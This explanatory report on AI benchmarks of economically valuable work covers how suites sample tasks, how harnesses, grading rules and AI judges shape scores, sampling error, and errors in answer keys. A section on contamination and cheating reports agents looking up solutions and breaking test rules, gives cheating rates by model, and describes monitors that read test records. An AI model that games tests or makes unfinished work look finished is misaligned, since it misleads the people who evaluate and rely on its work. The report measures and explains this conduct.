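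| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files; no web access |
| Judge | Experts, comparing with a human's work | Evaluators, comparing with a human's work | AI, using a list of criteria |
| Top score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

### Why the scores differ so much

According to Brand and Burnham, the top scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval, 4% on RLI and 30% on APEX-Agents. All three suites are meant to measure economically valuable work, so why did one generation of models look nearly as good as professionals on GDPval and nearly useless on RLI?

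Task length explains little of the difference in scores, even though RLI projects are longer. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three suites, and models did much worse on it than on GDPval. Within GDPval, models did worse on longer tasks. But in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update on RLI, success rates were flat or rose slightly as the hours a project would take a person increased. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

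The type of product probably matters more. Models in early 2026 were far better at text than at sound, video or 3D shapes, which make up most of RLI. Mazeika and colleagues examined why AI products failed and found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The rules for passing also differ. A GDPval expert can prefer a report that contains a mistake if the human's report is worse, but one wrong number is enough to fail an APEX-Agents task. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the APEX-Agents criteria on average but completed only 24.0% of the tasks, so the strict rule lowered its score by 15.5 points. The APEX-Agents professionals could also test their draft tasks on leading models and make them harder. Brand and Burnham were unsure how much this made the tasks differ from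 ordinary work.

Weak harnesses probably also held down scores on RLI and APEX-Agents, as Brand and Burnham suspected. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) later found this for APEX-Agents, where agents did better with a command shell than without one.

The 74% and the 4% are therefore estimates of different quantities, and averaging them would not produce a better estimate of either. A company that wants product animations should look at RLI and largely ignore GDPval, and a company that wants insurance reports should do the opposite.

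The February scores are out of date. On RLI, the Center for AI Safety measured 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, relays figures that Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Brand and Burnham had expected RLI to take the longest of the three to saturate, but its top score rose tenfold in nine months. Some of the increase is due to larger testing budgets. The original budget was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and by July it was $150 for Fable 5.

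Recent GDPval results are harder to interpret. The 84.9% for GPT-5.5 comes from *LLM Benchmark Watch*, a machine-written news digest and a weak source. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models' work only with other models' work. The resulting Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess, rank the models against each other but don't show whether they are better or worse than human professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra's work would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol's.

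### Sampling the whole economy or the most profitable fields

Two later suites select work in opposite ways. *Agents' Last Exam*, led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers as many fields as possible. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) started from O*NET and the federal classification of occupations, grouped occupations that use similar software, and left out those whose core work isn't digital. They deliberately did not rank industries by economic size. The suite has 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields, though 323 were still awaiting a final check when they published the paper. Many of the tasks are past projects that took an expert days or weeks.

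A program scores Agents' Last Exam by examining the files that an agent produces, usually by comparing them with an expert's reference version. This saves the hours of expert judgment that GDPval requires, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But it restricts what the suite can include. Sun and colleagues would reject the task "design a role-playing game with monsters" because there is no correct answer to compare with. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can check the maps and characters against the original, but most clients who hire a game designer want a new game. The best system at release, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, scored below 50% on the easiest tier of tasks and below 10% on the hardest.

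The research firm SemiAnalysis explicitly rejected this approach when it built GDPx. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields that can profitably use the most capable models, and that anyone tracking those models should test them there. The suite covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research, and intentionally leaves out government, real estate and insurance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suite has 206 tasks, made with 14 specialised partners, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is in first place. The top score at launch was 12%.

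The best part of the argument is that nobody will use an AI system for a task if it costs more than the task is worth, so a high score on such tasks would exaggerate the system's economic effect. But the claim about the first trillion dollars is a forecast, and a suite that covers only the expected major customers can't show that the forecast was wrong. If insurers turned out to be major customers, GDPx would contain no evidence of it. Prices also fall, so a task that isn't worth the cost of a leading model this year may be worth it next year.

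*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto 1,016 American occupations and found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming, while most labour and economic value lie elsewhere. About half of GDPx's domains also concern computing or AI. Another way to choose tasks is to ask workers. *JobBench* (2026) picked 35 occupations partly by how willing workers were to hand over their tasks. It argues that choosing tasks by economic value alone leads developers to build replacements for workers.

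Which sample is better depends on the question being asked. An investor trying to predict a laboratory's revenue has good reason to prefer GDPx. A labour ministry planning for unemployment needs clerks and insurance staff in the sample, whether or not SemiAnalysis expects them to be profitable customers. A company with one use in mind can ignore the dispute and look for the tasks closest to its own.

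The dispute is also less about weighting than it first appears, because GDPval scores are not weighted by money. OpenAI used GDP only to decide which sectors to include, then gave every occupation the same number of tasks. Even for choosing sectors, GDP share is a crude guide, because much of real estate's share is rent, which no office worker produces. Weighting by money can change a result considerably. The projects that Manus completed at RLI's launch were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the value. This was about half its automation rate, because it had mostly succeeded on cheap projects.

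The low GDPx scores are partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. Kan and colleagues describe wanting tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, and the top score was 12%. Nearly every model scored exactly zero on finance and law. The zeros in law show that the GDPx legal tasks are so hard that they don't distinguish between current models, not that models are incapable of legal work. Gemini 3 Flash had already passed 25.9% of the legal tasks in APEX-Agents ten months earlier.

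### What the samples leave out

One of GDPval's public tasks, as Brand and Burnham summarise it, is to prepare a price quote as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns an Excel file. An expert can judge whether the equipment meets the standards, the prices add up and the file is fit to send.

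At a real company, an account manager would typically also have to:

- ask what the client wants the equipment for, in case the request names the wrong model or leaves out an accessory;
- find out from the factory whether it can deliver in time;
- know how much discount the company will tolerate, which may not be written down anywhere;
- get the terms past the finance department;
- negotiate when the client comes back with a lower offer from a competitor;
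- deal with the consequences months later if the price was too low or the machines arrived with the wrong plugs.

A model could produce an excellent spreadsheet without being able to do any of this. The omissions are mostly deliberate, because a test needs the same conditions for everyone and a result that someone can grade. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that involve communication between people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues exclude tutoring and project management, among other things. In all three suites the agent gets one prompt, cannot ask questions, and hands in one set of results.

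Clear instructions make a task easier to grade but less like ordinary office work. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a suite of healthcare and finance tasks, reports that experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less detail by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. The experiment tested only GPT-5, which is now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. APEX-Agents is closer to office work because the agent has to search through clutter, but the files always contain everything it needs. In a real office, only a colleague may know the answer.

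Responsibility over time is even harder to sample. An employee who makes a bad assumption in March may have to deal with the consequences in June, and should do better the next time. Two newer suites include part of this, though neither puts a real client's money at risk. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents a series of connected assignments, so that experience from earlier jobs can help with later ones. It also describes ClawMark, a suite that simulates several days of work while the services the agent uses change.

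Some work produces no file that a judge could grade immediately. For example, nobody knows whether search-engine optimisation has succeeded until the rankings change. Even in the professions that APEX-Agents covers, core activities take up only part of the week. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent 47% of their time on these activities. Meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time made up the rest.

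### Whether high scores would mean automated jobs

Brand and Burnham concluded in February 2026 that progress on GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents should correlate with real usefulness, but that even very high scores would not imply the automation of whole jobs. They expected professionals to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

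The claim that scores correlate with usefulness is plausible, but it came with little direct evidence. Nearly all AI scores rise over time, and so does AI's usefulness, so the two would correlate even if the suites measured something irrelevant. A better test is whether the higher-scoring of two current models is also the more useful one. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, but scored 69% to Sol's 60% on Artificial Analysis's version of a business-workflow benchmark. If two tests of office work rank the same models in opposite orders, at least one of them is a poor guide to which model a given office should buy. Field trials can settle this better than any comparison between suites.

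The claim about whole jobs is better supported. If AI did all the core work of the professionals in the APEX-Agents survey, instantly and with no need for checking, their other work would still take up 53% of their current hours. AI may also take over some of the emails and administration, but a high score on these suites wouldn't be evidence of that.

Checking takes time too, and Patwardhan and colleagues provide a formula for how much. Suppose a professional asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

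$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time to review its work, $H$ the time the professional would need alone, and $w$ the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's. On the 220 public tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person and had a $w$ of 39%. So the expected time is about 360 minutes, and the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as before. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been slower than without AI.

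On the same figures, even a model that won every time would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast if somebody still reviewed everything. The formula is too pessimistic about review, because people get quicker at it and can ask for a correction without starting again, but it also ignores the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

Epoch AI has since tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index. None met the standard that Epoch expects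 of an employee. Epoch is a single research organisation with its own standards, and an insurance office might get different results. But as Brand and Burnham's argument would lead us to expect, models that do very well on self-contained tasks still fell short on work that comes with a context.

Brand and Burnham's argument is weakest for freelancers. A client who commissions a logo is buying a single task, and they acknowledge that a tidy, self-contained brief is fairly realistic for freelance work. If an AI system can produce an acceptable logo, a designer can lose that commission even though nobody has automated the designer's whole job. A score of 41.3% on RLI could therefore mean a substantial loss of income in some trades.

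How much work freelancers lose will also depend on whether clients can tell good work from bad. In one RLI project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety found this by opening the 3D file, which a client without the right software might never do.

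## Running and grading: how an attempt becomes a score

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 65% of a set of everyday tasks in one harness (the software around the model) and 55% of the same tasks in another. Both figures are valid, because a score belongs to a whole configuration: the model, the harness, the reasoning time allowed, the number of attempts, and the grading rule. Changing any of these can move the score by more than the gap between competing models.

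### One errand from request to grade

The two Astra scores come from a test of AI agents on 100 everyday tasks, which Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) describe in *ShellBench*. They started with about 10.5 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share, grouped similar ones, and had developers build tasks around the common types.

In one task, the user wants one restaurant for dinner that evening for a friend, Zainab, and her group. The agent has to write a short note that recommends a restaurant, lists the alternatives it ruled out, and cites the exact files that established the budget and timing. It gets 180 files, including old receipts and saved web pages. One saved page lists Marlowe Bistro as open until 22:00, but an email confirms a private hire there that night. Baan Thai has a table, but one available booking is at a more distant branch. Somebody in the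 group can't eat shellfish, and a chat message adds that this includes shrimp paste.

Koc and colleagues ran this task with 19 models in up to five harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. A harness gives the model its instructions and its tools for reading files and running commands. Each model had three attempts at each of three effort settings, which control how much it reasons. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, then checked each note against nine criteria, one at a time, without seeing the reference answer.

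Of the 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. The success rate is therefore 98% if success means choosing the right restaurant, or 26% if it means meeting every criterion. The lower figure is defensible because the user asked for the files, but nearly all of the answers would have satisfied someone who only needed a restaurant.

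Test makers also have to decide when an agent must stop. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the limits for AA-Briefcase, the firm's suite of simulated office projects. An agent has up to 500 turns per task, no internet access and nobody to ask for help, and the system ends any command that runs for more than 20 minutes. The agent must submit its files by calling a particular tool, and even a perfect report gets no credit if it isn't submitted.

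### Harnesses and effort settings

Across the 18 models that ran in all five ShellBench harnesses, the choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of harness. Within one harness, the best and worst models were typically 47.9 percentage points apart. For one model, the best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart. But among the five highest-scoring models, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. Koc and colleagues selected these five by score, which partly explains the narrow gap between models. Still, buyers mostly choose between leading models, so the harness deserves as much of their attention as the model.

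| Model | Pi | Codex | Claude Code | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 64.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 50.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 63.7% | 54.1% | 60.4% | 56.3% |

GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.2 in Codex but loses to it in Claude Code. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks last of the five at the lowest effort and first at the highest. Gemini 4 Carbon does worse with more effort. Rerunning all the tasks typically changed a configuration's score by about two points, so chance doesn't explain most of these differences.

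It would be natural to expect each model to do best in its own developer's harness, but Astra did best in Pi and Fable in Hermes. A harness also affects the bill. Astra cost an estimated $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, where its score was slightly lower. (The OpenClaw Foundation led the study, and its own harness came third of five on average.)

Some of the harness effect looks like incompatibility between model and harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed every criterion in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, but in almost none of its runs in other harnesses. Koc and colleagues treat this as a sign that the agent left no output, but their data don't show whether the model, the harness or a server was at fault. The data also don't show which part of a harness matters, because the instructions, tools and runtime all change together.

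These results show that weak elicitation can seriously mislead anyone who reads a low score as a limit on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.8% at its lowest effort setting and 48.9% at its highest. The study didn't use some of the settings OpenAI offers for GPT-6.2 Astra, so that model may be able to score above 66.4%. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra's score depended even more heavily on the harness.

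Artificial Analysis runs all models under the same conditions, which makes comparisons fair but may not show each model's best performance. On its science tasks, the harness stops any command after 30 seconds unless the agent runs it in the background. A model used to another harness could lose marks for this without being any worse at science. A developer that tunes a harness to its own model gets closer to the model's best performance, but a customer who installs the standard version may not get the same results.

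### What different grading rules reward

A dinner note that is perfect except for one missing file name would score zero under ShellBench's rule. If the score were the share of criteria met, the note would score 89%, for meeting eight of the nine criteria. A program that checked only for the restaurant's name would give it full marks, and a judge comparing it with another model's note might or might not prefer it.

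Program checks cost little to run and give the same verdict every time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 software and systems tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and an attempt passes only if it passes every automated test. But the tests can be wrong. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index* describes collecting the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejecting roughly a third as broken. One checker required log messages in a format that the instructions never specified. Another accepted a program that output a fixed value without doing the computation. In another benchmark, the simulation never triggered the events an agent was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. The share of broken tasks is probably much lower among ordinary tasks, because a task that nobody can pass will end up among the hardest.

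Rubrics, lists of criteria for a judge to check, can cover qualities that are hard to check with code, such as whether a memo explains its reasoning. On GDP.pdf, a suite of 100 questions about long professional documents, an attempt passes only if it meets all of the roughly 13 criteria for its task. A model that met 95% of the criteria would pass only about half the tasks if its misses fell at random, since $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$. Artificial Analysis also reports the average share of criteria met, which is the better guide for a user who will correct the answer.

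AutomationBench-AA gives zero credit for a broken rule. Its 657 tasks are office workflows in simulated business software, and the score for a task is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent breaks any guardrail} \\ \dfrac{\text{objectives met}}{\text{all objectives}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where a guardrail is something that is true at the start and must stay true, and an objective is something the agent must bring about. An agent that updates every customer record but sends one client's prices to another gets zero. An agent that does nothing also gets zero, though no manager would regard the two as equally bad. And the guardrails cover only the harms that the test makers thought of.

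ShellBench counts safety toward the pass mark and also reports it separately. Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of all attempts, and in 11.2% of attempts that were otherwise entirely correct. ShellBench uses "safety" broadly. On the tasks chosen for release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often, in 76% of attempts, required a plan to cover a child's school pickup. An agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup.

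The overall safety failure rate also depends on which models are in the study. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 15.7% at the first release in November, based on 53,100 attempts by 12 models. The researchers then added seven models and 31,500 attempts, about 19% of which failed a safety criterion. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 9.4%.

Pairwise comparison is useful when quality is easier to recognise than to define. On GDPval-AA, where AI judges compare models' work in pairs, Artificial Analysis converts the choices into ratings with a statistical model that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, the probability that a judge prefers submission $A$ to submission $B$ is

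$$P(A \succ B) = \eta\,\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} + (1-\eta)\,\frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two submissions and $\eta$ is the quality of the judge. At $\eta = 1$ the judge's choices follow the strengths, and at $\eta = 0.5$ the judge might as well toss a coin. The formula contains only the difference between the strengths, so if every model became equally much better overnight, the ratings wouldn't change.

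| Rule | Good work that scores badly | Bad work that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks | A correct solution in a format the checker doesn't expect | A fixed output with no computation behind it |
| Rubric, all items required | A sound answer with one minor omission | An answer with an error that no criterion covers |
| Pairwise preference | Usable work that loses to something better | Poor work that beats something worse |
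| Zero for a broken rule | A complete job with one trivial breach | A harmful action that no guardrail covers |

### How often AI judges agree with people

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many suites now use an AI model as the judge. Koc and colleagues tested their judge by asking people to grade a sample of 290 criteria without seeing its verdicts. They obtained a human reference verdict for 278 of these, though sometimes from only one person. The judge's verdict matched the human one on 250 of the 278, or 89.9%.

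Some agreement would happen by chance, because both the judge and the people passed most criteria. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge passed 71% of the criteria and the people passed 73%, which gives a $p_e$ of about 0.60. Kappa is then 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

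The judge's pass verdicts were more reliable than its fail verdicts. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes, but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria they confirmed 10 of 17 fails, so the safety failure rates may be too high, though 17 verdicts are too few to estimate by how much.

Small grading errors add up when a submission has to pass every criterion. If each passing verdict has a 94% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, eight passing verdicts have a 61% chance of all being right. The real figure may well be higher, because a note that meets the other criteria was probably written carefully. Comparing the results with human grades of whole submissions would settle this, but Koc and colleagues didn't collect those grades.

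GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the models under test and finished third, 1.1 points behind the leader. It had helped build the benchmark too, by sorting user requests into types and doing trial runs of the tasks. A result this close would be more convincing with an independent judge, though none of this proves that GPT-6.1 Sol favoured its own work.

Artificial Analysis tries to reduce such bias on AA-Briefcase with panels of three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single member of the panel decides each verdict, without a vote, so a mistake by that judge stands, but any preference for its own family affects only some of the verdicts. On other tests the firm uses one judge throughout, which can be much weaker than the models it grades. For example, GPT-6 Luna, which came last on ShellBench with 18.8%, applies the rubric in FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to real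 software. Using a weaker judge is defensible because checking an answer against a list is usually easier than producing it, but such a judge may be more likely to accept a mistake that is stated confidently.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. If the tasks are a random sample of $n$ from a larger population, and the system solves a share $p$ of them, the standard error is

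$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 50% on 66 tasks, the number in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the standard error is 6.2 percentage points. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 38% to 62%.

Repeating each task helps less than one might expect. Let $p_i$ be the system's chance of solving task $i$, and let it try each task $k$ times. Then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{k}\right)}$$

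Only the second term shrinks with more repeats. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each of the 66 tasks. If the system had a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, the standard error would fall to 3.6 points. If it always solved half of the tasks and never solved the other half, the standard error would stay at 6.2, because the repeats would give no new information. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. The test makers have to write more tasks to reduce the first term.

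An earlier version, Terminal-Bench 3.0, had 74 tasks. Its launch results list GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%. Each score has a standard error of up to 5.5 points, and the gap between them equals less than half a task. Because both systems attempted the same tasks, a better comparison counts the tasks that only one of them solved. If each had solved five that the other failed, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{10}/74$, or 4.3 points, and the gap would still be far too small to show which system is better. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that version 4.0, a maintenance release, removed eight of the 74 tasks and revised another twenty.

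The same caution applies to ShellBench, where the three leading models are within 1.1 points of each other on 100 tasks. Koc and colleagues publish the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, which is only 0.6 points for Astra in Pi. With a different set of 100 tasks, the uncertainty would be nearer five points.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most leaderboards report pass@1, but someone who gives an agent the same job every week needs to know the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is pass^k. For a system with a pass@1 of 90%, pass^5 depends on how the failures are distributed across tasks. If each attempt fails independently with a probability of 10%, pass^5 is $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. If the system always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, pass^5 is still 90%.

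If a system consistently fails the same jobs, a buyer can identify them in a trial and keep them for people, but if any job can go wrong on any day, somebody has to check everything.

GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench results are between the two. Its average pass@1 was 62.5%. If failures were independent and all tasks were equally hard, it would have succeeded on all three attempts 24% of the time and on at least one of them 95% of the time. The actual figures were 48.8% and 75.1%. About half of the sets of three attempts were all successes, a quarter were all failures, and the remaining quarter were mixed, even though the task and configuration were the same. A company that tried each job once would miss most of that variation.

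Easy questions can also reveal unreliability in very capable models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly in single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family and across repeated runs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The results don't show how often a model will get an ordinary easy question wrong, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, and one of the selection criteria was that a failure should look absurd.

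Few suites make consistency the main result. AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks from Artificial Analysis, does so by giving credit only if the agent is right in all five attempts.

### Wrong answers in the key

The research organisation FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. It used some human experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers to these questions and supported about 50%, and that the rest depended on interpretation.

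Ríos traces the errors to how the makers selected questions. They wanted questions that leading models failed, and a model will be marked wrong on nearly any question with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers, and that models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, along with all 50 bad ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Careful review could have caught many of the bad questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

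*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one good answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, so a model that uses one million, an equally standard choice, is marked wrong.

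The most complete audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The team classified 668 of the 2,500 questions as sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs concerned notation or an ambiguous condition, and the team lacked the expertise to settle many of the uncertain questions, so the 73% that were repaired or left uncertain were not all shown to be wrong.

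Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. The team used AI models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs, which may have biased some of the new answers towards what models tend to answer and so inflated the gain. But human experts made the final decisions, and the independent audits also found many errors, so most of the gain is probably real.

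Errors in the answer key also limit the score a system can earn by answering correctly. If 16% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 84%, and a higher score would be a reason to suspect that the system had been exposed to the key.

The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis now uses it in place of the original and warns that its scores on the two versions are not comparable. One reason is that Artificial Analysis previously used only text questions, while 272 of the questions in HLE-Diamond include images. A model that can't process images receives only the text of those questions and is still scored out of 1,000.

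### Contamination and cheating

The usual defence against contamination is to keep the questions private. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA on unpublished tasks, and when it revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, it removed the 600 questions it had published. But keeping questions private also stops outsiders from checking them, which is how they found the errors in Humanity's Last Exam. Koc and colleagues compromise by choosing 20 of their 100 tasks for release.

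An agent with access to files or the internet can also find an answer during the test, even if its training data contained nothing useful. NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test is supposed to imitate. In FrontierCode 2.0, an automatic scanner checks the record of each attempt and scores the attempt zero if it finds that the agent looked up the solution.

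Some agents go further and break the rules of the test. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

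A cheating rate can't be subtracted from a benchmark score, because an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, or cheat and fail anyway, and a different benchmark may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. But when one model cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred and another in more than half, a comparison of their raw scores is hard to trust unless somebody has checked how each model got its score. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, does this with an AI monitor that reads the records of its tests, but it treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

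A high cheating rate also matters to a buyer because an agent that makes unfinished work look finished in a test could well do the same with a quarterly report. The office may be less likely to catch it, since a test usually has a carefully written checker, while office work often gets only a glance from a busy colleague.

### The model tested and the product used

People mostly use AI through products, which may have different harnesses, settings and safeguards from the test. Faisal points out that the ShellBench researchers didn't test the companies' own consumer apps, such as OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence of how well those apps handle the same errands.

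Artificial Analysis and Surge AI, which created the GDP.pdf test, give models its documents in different ways. Artificial Analysis extracts the text and sends it to the model, with page images if the model accepts them. Surge AI sends the original file and lets the provider's software process it. Artificial Analysis avoids that software because it wants to compare models, and differences between providers' software could distort the comparison. Customers who upload a PDF will often depend on that software, though, if their provider offers it. The two companies also use different judges, so Artificial Analysis doesn't treat its scores as comparable with Surge AI's, even though the tasks are the same.

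Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its name doesn't identify who is running it. Koc and colleagues left DeepSeek V4.1 Flash out of the Hermes harness because, in the standard setup, they couldn't control which company's servers would answer. A customer using that setup would have the same problem and probably wouldn't notice.

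## Averaging different tasks into one index

Combining test scores into one index requires deciding how much each test counts. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a useful example because the firm publishes its weights and has revised them often. Changing the weights alone can reverse the order of two models on the index.

### From nine tests to one number

Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, with each category worth 25%. The last column of the table lists the leaders that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when it launched version 5 in October.

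| Category | Test | What the system does | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Simulated office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
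| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and systems tasks | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not guessing | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

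Eight of the tests produce percentages, which are easy to average. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which has no natural zero or maximum, so the firm converts the rating $E$ to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$x = \frac{E - 500}{2000}$$

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2,500 count as 1. An extra 100 Elo points raise $x$ by 0.05, which raises the index by 0.75 points at a weight of 15%.

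The 2,000 in this formula acts as a second weight. If the firm had used a range of 1,000, the same 100 Elo points would have moved the index by 1.5 points. In October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a rating of 1,812 and Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,609. On the usual Elo scale, that 203-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about three comparisons out of four, but it adds only 1.5 points to that model's index score. Terminal-Bench-Science has the same official weight of 15%, but the gap there between GPT-6 Astra (63%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (34%) makes a difference of more than four index points.

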